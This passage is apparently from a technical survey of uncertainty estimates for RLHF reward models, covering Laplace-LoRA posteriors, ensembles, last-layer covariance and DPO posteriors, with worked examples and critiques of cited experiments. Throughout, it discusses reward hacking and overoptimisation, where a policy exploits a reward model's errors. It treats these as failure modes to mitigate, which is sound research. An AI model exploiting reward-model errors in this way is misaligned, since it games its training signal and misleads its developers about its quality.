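Yang and colleagues tested two ways to mark down uncertain responses. With Λ = gᵀΣg, they are

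- standard-deviation penalty: r_MAP − k√Λ
- variance penalty: r_MAP − kΛ

Under a Gaussian posterior, the standard-deviation penalty with k = 1 scores each response at roughly the 16th percentile of its reward distribution. The variance penalty does not correspond to a fixed percentile, and its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so preserving the ranking under the variance penalty requires halving k.

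Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a theoretical justification for the variance penalty. They imagine an adversary who may replace the reward distribution with a worse one but pays τ times the KL divergence between the two. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², lowering the mean by δ costs τδ²/(2s²). The adversary does the most damage at δ = s²/τ, which leaves an effective reward of

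μ − s²/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, so β = 0.1 gives k = 5. They say they do this for simplicity, and that the two numbers have different roles and need not match. The paper has no experiments.

Bayesian reasoning alone does not require a penalty for uncertainty. If the posterior is correct and the aim is to maximise expected reward, the best response is the one with the highest posterior mean, however uncertain its reward is. Hahami and colleagues even derive a bonus of s²/(2β) for uncertain responses by treating the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, which is another standard starting point. The reason to add a penalty is therefore either an aversion to risk or a belief that the posterior means are too high for unfamiliar responses.

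That belief is reasonable for a reward model selecting from many candidates. Suppose 12,500 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for most of them but 1.2 for 125 unusual ones. The largest error will be about 1.2 among the ordinary responses and about 3.1 among the unusual ones, so best-of-n will almost always choose an unusual response. A correct posterior mean would prevent this by pulling the unusual scores towards the prior, but the MAP reward of an adapter trained without weight decay lacks this correction.

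In this example, the ordinary responses win once k reaches about 2.1 with the standard-deviation penalty, or about 1.4 with the variance penalty. With fewer candidates, the largest errors are smaller and the required k changes, so a k tuned at one n may not suit another.

### The offset that comparisons leave open

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant C(x), which can differ for each prompt x. Reward models trained on the same data may end up with different values of C(x), which makes statistics such as the minimum across several models meaningless.

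A single reward model with a posterior has a version of the same problem. If its head includes a bias b, b adds the same number to every reward. It cancels from every comparison, so it receives no gradient and contributes no curvature. Without weight decay, b keeps its initial value. If the posterior includes b, the variance of b remains 1/λ however many comparisons there are. This adds 1/λ to the variance of each reward and to the covariance between any two rewards, so it cancels from the variance of their difference. Hidden features that are the same for both responses in every training pair have a similar effect.

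Part of each reward's variance therefore comes from the prior and is irrelevant to which response is better. This part affects the two penalties differently. For example, three responses to one prompt might have rewards of 2.0, 2.6 and 1.7, with standard deviations of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.1. The table gives their penalised scores with k = 1, before and after adding the same independent offset, with variance 1, to all three rewards.

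| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Minus variance | 1.91 | 1.16 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Minus standard deviation, with offset | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Minus variance, with offset | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 1 |

The offset changes the choice under the standard-deviation penalty because it raises the three standard deviations to 1.04, 1.56 and 1.00, which brings them closer together. Under the variance penalty, the offset lowers all three scores by 1, so the ranking stays the same. A bias with λ = 1 would produce this offset, so a prior on a parameter that has no effect on preferences can determine which response a user sees.

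The covariance term removes the offset. If responses 1 and 2 are otherwise independent, the variance of their difference is 1.09 + 2.44 − 2 × 1 = 1.53, the same as without the offset. Ignoring the covariance would give 3.53. With the correct variance, the chance that response 2 has the higher reward is 69 per cent, rather than 63 per cent. Response 2 is probably better, and the penalties that reject it do so because it might be much worse.

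An offset leaves the variance penalty's ranking of responses unchanged only if it is independent of the rest of each reward. If the offset has a covariance of 0.2 with the part specific to response 1, the variance of that reward becomes 1 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.49. Its penalised score falls to 0.51, and response 3 ranks first with 0.69. In a real reward model, the features that create the offset also interact with those that distinguish the responses, so some correlation is likely.

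One remedy is to measure each reward relative to the average over all candidates for the prompt. The variance is then (g − ḡ)ᵀΣ(g − ḡ), where ḡ is the average gradient. Any common offset cancels exactly, correlated or not. The method works best with many candidates. With only the three above, response 2 makes up a third of the average, which cancels a third of its own deviation, and response 2 wins under both penalties.

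Another remedy is to fix the reward level during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add η(r_w + r_l)² to the loss for each pair, with a small positive η, which pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero. *RewardUQ* and *ActiveUltraFeedback (2026)*, a method for choosing which comparisons to label, use similar terms so that arbitrary offsets between ensemble members don't look like uncertainty. In a Laplace posterior, the curvature would also have to include this term. Each pair adds 8η to the curvature for the bias, so with λ = 1 and η = 0.01, 1,000 pairs would reduce the bias's variance from 1 to 1/81. This reduction comes from the convention of centring rewards at zero, since the annotators gave no information about where the centre should be.

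### The best-of-n experiment

The main test of a LoRA posterior on a reward model is Yang and colleagues' *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They followed Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model in place of human annotators:

1. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human preferences from the AlpacaFarm dataset to serve as the gold model.
2. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote two responses to each prompt in the Alpaca instruction dataset, and the gold model chose between them.
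3. They trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on these choices as the proxy reward model, using rank-8 adapters and no weight decay, and then applied Laplace-LoRA.
4. The 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 validation prompts. The proxy selected among them, with and without a penalty, and the gold model scored the selected responses.

The results plot reward against the KL divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling, which has a simple formula. For a given response, let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below it. Under ordinary sampling, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

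KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

If responses repeat or tie, the true divergence is smaller than the formula's value. The workshop version of Yang and colleagues' paper has a plus sign where the minus should be. With the correct sign, 12,500 samples correspond to about 8.4 nats, 64 samples to 3.2 and 16 samples to 1.8. The formula is the same for any continuous score, so comparing penalised and unpenalised selection at equal KL means comparing them at equal n.

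Yang and colleagues used the same N = 12,500 responses to each prompt for every n. They sorted the responses from lowest to highest proxy score and took a weighted average of their gold scores, giving the response in position i the weight C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the probability that response i would have the highest proxy score of n responses drawn at random from the pool. With four responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At n = 12,500, all the weight falls on the top response to each prompt, so the far end of each curve, where overoptimisation is most severe, depends on only 1,000 responses.

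The proxy score rose steadily with n, as it must when responses are selected by proxy score. Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall, but only at very large KL. Both penalties reduced the decline. They performed similarly overall, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at lower KL. The paper plots normalised scores but gives no table of gains, so the improvement is hard to compare with other work.

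Yang and colleagues tried k values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and then values up to 30. They found that large values hurt the standard-deviation penalty more, and they describe the variance penalty as more robust. But the same k does not make the two penalties equally strong. For a reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, k = 10 subtracts 2.0 under the standard-deviation penalty and 0.4 under the variance penalty. The variance penalty may seem more robust only because it is weaker. Choosing k is also harder outside the experiment, where there is no gold model to show when the penalty has become too strong.

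The July 2024 revision gives formulas for combining the Laplace variance with an ensemble of reward models. For an equal mixture of ensemble members with rewards rᵢ and Laplace variances Λᵢ, standard probability theory gives

total variance = average of Λᵢ + average of (rᵢ − r̄)²

If two ensemble members give rewards of 3 and 1, each with a Laplace variance of 0.5, their combined variance is 1.5. This is the average Laplace variance, 0.5, plus the variance between the two rewards, 1. The first term covers uncertainty around each trained adapter, and the second covers disagreement between them. If the members have different offsets, the second term includes those too, so each member's rewards need centring first.

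The looping answer that the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9 also comes from the revision. Because comparisons do not fix the level of either model's rewards, the gap of 8.0 does not measure the proxy's error. The answer's rank among other responses to the same prompt would be better evidence. For the looping answer to lose to an ordinary response with a proxy score of 3, its standard deviation would have to be at least 4.1 larger under the standard-deviation penalty with k = 1, or its variance at least 4.1 larger under the variance penalty.

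Yang and colleagues also report that the penalty grew at higher KL, and regard this as a promising sign that the posterior was detecting unfamiliar responses. Sensitivity to the adapter weights could also explain the growth. When the curvature from the data is small, Λ is close to ‖g‖²/λ, so the variance penalty falls mainly on responses whose reward is sensitive to those weights. These may be the same responses that receive extreme scores, whatever comparisons the model was trained on. Running the experiment with ‖g‖² in place of Λ would show whether the preference data contribute anything to the penalty, but the paper does not report this control.

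The experiment's scale also limits its practical relevance. Few applications draw thousands of responses to each prompt, and at 16 or 64 samples the unpenalised proxy's gold score had not yet started to fall. Computing all the variances took 12.5 million backward passes, which is feasible for a 70-million-parameter reward model but would take far more compute for one a hundred times larger.

### The reinforcement-learning claim

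In the conclusion of the July 2024 revision, Yang and colleagues say that the method also improves reinforcement learning, but the paper contains no results to support this. The appendix introduces details of the reinforcement-learning setup, but none follow. In the earlier version, which they presented at an ICLR workshop in 2024, they claim an improvement only for best-of-n.

The best-of-n result is weak evidence that the penalty would help in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy instead of choosing among its existing responses. Training with a penalised reward favours responses with high scores and low variance, including any whose scores are too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data gave increasingly different scores to a policy's responses as reinforcement learning progressed, so a posterior fitted to the original comparisons would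 have to remain informative as the responses became less like those in the comparisons.

Under the variance penalty, an independent offset lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under the standard-deviation penalty, the offset shrinks the difference between the penalties for certain and uncertain responses, as in the three-response example.

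### Later and larger tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Laplace-LoRA reward experiment. *RewardUQ* is larger in most respects, with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and up to 273,000 training comparisons. But its Laplace posterior covers only the head, and it tests neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF (2026)* compares its method with many alternatives, including dropout and ensembles, but not with Laplace-LoRA.

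Penalising uncertain rewards has more support than this particular posterior does. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove that best-of-n with a lower confidence bound on the reward approaches the best achievable choice, with a shortfall that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Their guarantee requires a statistically valid bound, which a Laplace approximation around an overtrained adapter may not provide.

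Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested penalised best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per prompt. They judged the selected responses by whether the final answer was correct, so they did not need a gold reward model. Their penalty is the error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, so the experiment tests the selection rule but not the adapter posterior. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 samples, compared with 81.1 per cent at 512 samples with the penalty.

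However, ignoring the reward and selecting the response with the smallest penalty reached 80.3 per cent. On two other problem sets, with 512 samples, this was more accurate than combining the penalty with the reward (11.9 against 10.1 per cent, and 22.1 against 11.0 per cent). Most of the benefit may therefore have come from preferring typical responses. Yang and colleagues' experiment would need the same check, because a penalty with a large k also selects mainly for low variance.

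## Other estimates of reward uncertainty

A developer who wants to penalise uncertain rewards has several alternatives to a posterior over adapter weights. Ensembles measure disagreement between separately trained reward models, last-layer methods measure how unusual a response's final-layer features are, and probabilistic heads output a spread alongside the reward. The best-known experiments, from 2022 to 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old, but later comparisons still use the same designs.

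### Ensembles of complete reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues, the more pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

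Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate one formula. For K members with rewards rᵢ, the adversary described in the previous section leaves an effective reward of

−β log( (1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) )

The formula approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum reward as β approaches zero. For Gaussian rewards, it reduces to the earlier variance penalty with k = 1/(2β).

The choice matters most when a few members differ from the rest. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. With β = 1, the full formula gives 0.54 and the variance rule gives 0.78. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −12.0, far below the lowest reward from any member.

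Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members and Gaussian rewards, its relative error is about 71 per cent. In about 1.8 per cent of cases, the estimated variance will by chance be less than a tenth of the true variance. Among 12,500 candidate responses, about 220 would therefore largely escape the penalty, and best-of-n will tend to select those with high scores. A Laplace posterior gives the variance in closed form, which avoids this sampling error, although its approximations introduce other errors.

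Storage is the other drawback. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma require roughly 90 gigabytes.

### Ensembles of adapters

Sharing one frozen model removes most of that storage. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that adapters with different random starting values still gave poor uncertainty estimates, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. They therefore added a term that pushes the members' A matrices apart. If Ā stacks these matrices on top of one another, training maximises

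log σ( average over members of r_w − r_l ) + c · ‖Ā‖_* / ‖Ā‖_F

The nuclear norm ‖Ā‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm ‖Ā‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. For five rank-8 adapters, the ratio ‖Ā‖_*/‖Ā‖_F reaches its maximum of 6.3 when all 40 rows are orthogonal and equally long, and is at most 2.8 when the five matrices are identical. Random starting matrices with 4,096 inputs already reach more than 99 per cent of the maximum, so the term can do little except stop the members from aligning during training.

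As with Riaz and colleagues' similar term, more preference data does not necessarily reduce the disagreement between members. The labels constrain only the members' average reward gap, so two members with gaps of 5 and −1 incur the same loss as two members with gaps of 2 each. Training therefore does not discourage disagreement, even on pairs in the dataset.

Zhai and colleagues used the spread across ensemble members in reinforcement learning. They argue that the usual KL penalty protects weakly against bad responses, because the penalty on a sampled response becomes negative once the policy is less likely than the reference policy to produce it. They subtract a multiple of u − ū from the reward, where u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards and ū is the running average of u over earlier responses.

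Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a 350-million-parameter reward model and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and relabelled the data with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. For helpful dialogue, they kept the human labels and used Llama-2-7B for both the reward model and the policy. They report that the uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimisation and improved gold reward. The dialogue result needs some caution, because the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to evaluate. They chose it because it had more training data.

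*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid training extra models. They take the final hidden features z of every response in the training comparisons and compute

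M = λI + Σ zzᵀ, with uncertainty b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) for a new response

The uncertainty is high when z points in a direction that is rare in the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the reward is at most this quantity plus a constant if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. Real networks meet the width condition only approximately. In practice, b is a penalty strength that the developer has to choose.

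A Laplace posterior over the head uses the same kind of expression but builds its matrix from differences between paired responses. If a feature equals 1 in both responses of 1,000 training pairs, M contains 2,000 observations of it, and its variance with λ = 1 falls to 1/2,001. In the Laplace posterior its variance stays at 1, because the paired responses never differ in that feature. The formula from Zhang and colleagues thus measures how closely a response resembles the training responses. It suppresses the arbitrary offset discussed in the previous section, but it can also assign a low variance to a feature that the comparisons never tested.

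Their adversarial policy optimisation method, AdvPO, also changes how the penalty works. Penalising each response separately assumes the worst reward for every response at once, even if no single reward model could produce all those errors together. AdvPO instead looks for the one set of head weights, within a confidence region, that is worst for the policy as a whole. If g is the average of z over the policy's responses minus its average over a set of reference responses, the policy's expected advantage falls by

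b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Suppose one response has an uncertain feature of +1 and another has −1. Penalizing each response separately reduces both rewards. But a head that underrates the first response must overrate the second, so the errors cancel in the average and AdvPO applies no penalty. Subtracting the reference responses also cancels any common offset.

To test the uncertainty estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter reward and policy models. They scored responses every ten steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) training. The last-layer estimate rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the divergence less well on summaries, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not help. The three models together were about the size of the single reward model, so each was a weaker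 reward model.

They then trained policies on human preferences and judged pairs of responses using both GPT-4 and human labelling. The table gives AdvPO's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.0 | 57.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 11.5 | 37.0 |
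| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 12.5 | 57.0 |
| Five rank-32 LoRA adapters | 46.5 | 68.0 |

The LoRA ensemble did worst, even though Zhang and colleagues tried both separately trained adapters and Zhai and colleagues' method and reported the better result. On both tasks, AdvPO beat the ensemble by a wider margin than it beat ordinary PPO. This suggests that the LoRA penalty gave worse results than no penalty, although win rates against one opponent do not always predict win rates against another. Either a badly chosen penalty strength or poor uncertainty estimates could explain this.

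The comparison changes both the policy objective and the uncertainty estimate, so it does not show that last-layer uncertainty is better than adapter uncertainty. On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage appears to come from the reference responses, since its margin over PPO fell from 57 to 16 points when PPO used them too. The penalty on each response, which is a cleaner test of the last-layer estimate, beat ordinary PPO by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 on summaries.

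### Heads that predict a distribution

A reward model can also output its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes one such model, from *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each response. The reward is a random draw from that Gaussian, and the preference probability is an average over draws.

This variance is aleatoric and difficult to learn from comparisons. A reward gap of 2 with a noise variance of 4 predicts a preference of about 78 per cent, as does a gap of 1.25 with no noise. A single pair cannot distinguish the two cases, so separating them depends on how the network generalises across pairs. The predicted variance need not be large on an unfamiliar response. An ensemble of such models can add an epistemic estimate, but it requires training and running several models.

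*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also predicts a mean and spread, but computes a response's uncertainty by comparing its reward distribution with those of recently sampled responses. During reinforcement learning, it subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward. The penalty for the same response can therefore change during training.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) shows that a head's predicted confidence may reflect little of the evidence. The model takes N example comparisons in its prompt and outputs a Beta distribution over the preference probability for a new pair. With a uniform prior and penalty weight λ_p, the loss for any single pair is lowest when the distribution's concentration is 2 + N/λ_p (a higher concentration means a narrower distribution). With λ_p = 1, this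 is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen, whether or not the examples are relevant. A trained network may not reach this optimum, but the objective still favors confidence according to the number of examples.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent each response by a list of non-negative random factors, most of them close to zero, and multiply these by random non-negative weights that all responses share. The factors represent ambiguity in the preferences, and the distribution over the shared weights represents epistemic uncertainty. However, they found that a coefficient of 10⁻⁵ on the KL terms worked well, whereas the standard variational objective uses 1. The prior therefore only weakly constrains the spread of the factors.

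Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons. It predicted 74.2 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 69.9 per cent for an ensemble. With Gemma 2 the figures were 77.2, 74.5 and 75.1 per cent. These gains in accuracy come before any uncertainty penalty, so they are more direct evidence for the sparse reward structure than for the uncertainty estimates. Duan and colleagues trained with LoRA but put no distribution on the adapter, and their baselines did not include an adapter posterior.

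Reinforcement learning with a larger version of this reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks by 7.5 points, from 67.5 to 75.0. Almost all of the gain came from two question-answering benchmarks, and scores on three others fell. The paper reports a rise of 12.15 points because its average for the original model does not match the eight scores listed.

### How the methods rank

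*RewardUQ* provides the broadest direct comparison. It covers an ensemble of eight rank-16 LoRA adapters, an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads, a Laplace posterior over a linear head, and dropout in a model trained with DPO. *RewardUQ* trains each method on three preference datasets and evaluates it on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

The comparison gives each reward an interval and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the ranking score is

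C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

The linear head scored highest in most settings but below the ensemble of small heads on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. When training started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout beat the two methods that kept the language model frozen. Starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs greatly improved the frozen methods' results, so a LoRA ensemble is most attractive when no suitable reward model exists. Because of the computation required, the LoRA results only cover models up to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest models in the comparison.

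The ranking score mixes accuracy with uncertainty. A reward model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and reports no uncertainty would score 0.40. A model that gets 70 right, and is confident about 40 of those and only 5 of its 30 errors, would score 0.41. The scores are nearly equal even though only the second model's uncertainty estimates help separate right from wrong answers, which they do fairly well.

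The linear head's success is also only weak evidence for the Laplace approximation. *RewardUQ* omits the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature to save computation. This factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it at least halves the standard deviation in directions that the data determine. The intervals then extend only half of this reduced standard deviation on either side of the mean. The method that ranked highly therefore combined an accurate head with narrow intervals, and a full posterior could rank differently.

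None of these comparisons includes a Laplace posterior over the adapter, so it is unclear from them how a Gaussian around one adapter would rank. The LoRA ensemble shows that adapting the earlier layers can help.

### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to all these estimates is that models with the same frozen base can share its errors, and the penalty on a bad response is then close to zero.

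Suppose each of K reward models has an error variance of v, and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from errors common to all of them. The error variance of the average reward is then

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

but the expected variance between members is only v(1 − ρ). With five members and ρ = 0.8, the average has an error variance of 0.84v, while the ensemble reports 0.2v. Training 50 members reduces the actual error variance only to about 0.80v. A policy trained against the average can continue to exploit the common part.

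In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensembles of fine-tuned language models estimated uncertainty poorly and were no better than random sampling for choosing which comparisons to label. They conjecture that a reward model has to stay close to its pretrained model to benefit from pretraining, and that this closeness removes the diversity an ensemble needs. They suggest using several smaller models, each pretrained separately.

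Eisenstein and colleagues later compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Both did better than single reward models, and those with different pretraining seeds generalised better, which supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture. But even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors in some cases. A shared base model is therefore not the only cause of similar errors. Models that differ only in seed still learn from the same text and preference labels.

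Enforcing diversity, as Zhai and colleagues do, is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs only one base model. It can prevent adapters from becoming copies of one another, but it does not specifically make them disagree about the responses they all misjudge. Adapters with different A matrices can still give the same high reward to a bad answer. A strong diversity term can also make adapters disagree about good responses, and the uncertainty penalty then discourages those responses.

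Training adapters on different base models addresses the cause more directly, and Eisenstein and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. Base models from different developers would probably vary more than models that differ only in seed, though they may still share much of their pretraining text. Rewards from different base models can also differ in scale, so a developer has to centre and rescale them before treating their spread as uncertainty.

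A Laplace posterior can help when ensemble members agree for lack of evidence. If a feature never differs within a training pair, linear heads trained to convergence with weight decay will all give it a weight of zero, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about it. The Laplace posterior keeps the prior variance for that weight, which lowers the score of a response in which the feature is unusually large. Yang and colleagues' formula for combining Laplace variances with an ensemble keeps this variance and adds the disagreement between members. If the members use different base models, the combined variance could flag both untested features and errors specific to one base model.

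Neither part reveals a consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer answers, because more comparisons only narrow the posterior around the biased reward. When the labels have such a bias, correcting the reward is more useful than measuring its uncertainty. On a test set where the worse answers are deliberately longer, Duan and colleagues reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.488 to 0.123 without training their model specifically to ignore length.

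### What each option costs

The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter reward model with 4,096 final features and rank-8 adapters on the queries and values. Stored models and heads take two bytes per number, and covariance and curvature factors take four. Each row gives the resources needed beyond those for one ordinary reward model.

| Option | Extra training | Extra storage | Extra work for each response |
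|---|---|---|---|
| Five complete reward models | 4 full runs | 56 gigabytes | 4 forward passes |
| Five adapters on one base | 4 adapter runs | 34 megabytes | 4 forward passes |
| Three adapters on three bases | 2 adapter runs | 28 gigabytes | 2 forward passes |
| Last-layer covariance | 1 pass over the data | 67 megabytes | 1 matrix-vector product |
| Head with a predicted variance | A new loss in the same run | 8 kilobytes | Almost none |
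| Laplace posterior over the adapter | 1 curvature pass over the data | 21 megabytes | 1 backward pass |

For a developer who already has a good reward model, the last-layer covariance is the natural first choice because it needs no retraining and adds almost no computation to reinforcement learning. However, it assumes that the final features capture what matters. A head that predicts a variance takes even less computation and suits tasks where annotators often disagree, but its variance does not reliably show where training data is missing.

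Five adapters are worth the extra passes when the starting model has had little preference training, because each run can learn different features and the average of their outputs may also be more accurate. Adapters on several base models use much more memory but offer the best protection against errors from pretraining. Multiple complete reward models on a single base model are hard to justify at this size, since they use far more memory and still share that base model's errors.

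The Laplace posterior over the adapter has a narrower use. After a single training run, it covers uncertainty in the earlier layers, which a last-layer covariance and a predicted variance leave out. Its backward pass takes less computation than four more forward passes but needs extra memory for activations. A developer considering it should compare it with the last-layer covariance on the same reward model, using the same selection rule and tuning the penalty separately for each.

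## Fitting a posterior under direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so a posterior over its adapter is a distribution over language models. Each adapter sampled from the posterior can be used both to predict which response an annotator will prefer and to generate text. Predicting preferences works much as it does for a reward model, but generating text is harder because the preference comparisons constrain the generated text only indirectly. There appears to be no published test of text generated from a Laplace or variational posterior over a DPO adapter, so the closest evidence comes from ensembles.

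### A likelihood for the adapter

For one comparison, let u be the log-ratio difference that β multiplies in the DPO loss:

u(θ) = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The adapter gives the annotator's choice a probability of p = σ(βu), and the DPO loss is −log p. As with a reward model, combining this likelihood with the Gaussian prior defines a posterior, and training with weight decay searches for its MAP adapter. The posterior exists even if annotators agree about every pair, because each likelihood factor is at most 1 and the prior integrates to 1. If the reference policy is the model without its adapter, the zero adapter at the centre of the prior gives each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred.

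In the DPO loss, β belongs to the likelihood, where it converts log-probability ratios into preference odds. It is distinct from the prior precision λ, which limits the size of the adapter weights and would do so even with no data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) instead presents DPO as MAP estimation under a prior on policies proportional to exp(−β KL(π ‖ π_ref)). But the negative logarithm of that posterior would contain a separate KL term, which the DPO loss lacks.

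Training code usually sets β directly and λ through weight decay. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used a β of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. With plain gradient descent on a loss averaged over N pairs, that weight decay corresponds to λ = 0.01N, or 600 for 60,000 pairs. The conversion is only rough here because they used AdamW, which rescales the gradients but not the decay.

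For given gradients and predicted preferences, the posterior spread of the preference gap βu depends only on λ/β². Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 while keeping λ at 1 reduces this ratio from 100 to 4, so a developer who changes β should choose λ again.

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) proposes choosing the prior scale from the outputs it implies, rather than by validation search or the marginal likelihood. A similar calculation is possible for DPO. Let G be the gradient of u with respect to one full weight matrix in the frozen model. For small updates, the prior standard deviation of βu is β√r‖G‖/λ. With r = 8, β = 0.1 and ‖G‖ = 500, a λ of about 70 gives a standard deviation of 2, which makes preferences between 12 and 88 per cent typical. Setting λ = 1 gives a standard deviation of 141, so under the prior, preferences are near-certain on almost every pair.

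### What one comparison contributes

The curvature has the same form as for a reward model, but the gap between the two scores is now βu, with gradient β∇u. Each pair therefore contributes

F_pair = β² p(1 − p) ∇u ∇uᵀ

The reference policy does not depend on θ, so it affects the curvature only through p. Any opening tokens that the two responses share cancel from ∇u, and every token after the responses diverge contributes to it. If these contributions are roughly uncorrelated, ‖∇u‖² grows in proportion to length. A comparison of two long answers then narrows the posterior more than a comparison of two short ones, although each supplies a single label.

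At β = 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 10 gives p = 0.73 and a weight β²p(1 − p) of 0.0020. A difference of 50 gives p = 0.993 and a weight of 0.000066, about 30 times smaller. A difference of 50 is not extreme for long responses, since it averages 0.25 nats per token over 200 tokens.

*P²-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, suggests as a heuristic that pairs separated more widely in the model's visual representations carry more Fisher information. A wider separation may well increase ∇u, but p(1 − p) shrinks once the model has learned to rank the pair confidently, so the heuristic may not hold for such pairs.

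Very large margins can leave the fitted posterior almost as wide as the prior. Suppose 10,000 pairs all depend on one weight w, with u = w in each, and the annotators always choose the same way. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the MAP weight is 33.6 and its variance is 0.24. If training without weight decay instead continues to w = 100, the total curvature from the pairs is only 0.0045 and the fitted variance is 0.995, close to the prior's 1. As in the earlier example of an overtrained reward model, the Laplace approximation is centred in the wrong place, since the true posterior is still narrow and lies near 33.6. Training to convergence with the λ used in the posterior avoids this.

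An overly wide posterior is more damaging in DPO than in a reward model, where it mainly makes predictions too cautious. In DPO, if the posterior is close to a broad prior, a sampled adapter can overwhelm the pretrained weights and make the model generate nonsense.

The same curvature can guide the choice of new comparisons. D-optimal design, as *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains, selects data that minimise the determinant of the parameters' covariance. For a DPO posterior with covariance Σ, labelling one more pair divides that determinant by

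1 + β² p(1 − p) ∇uᵀΣ∇u

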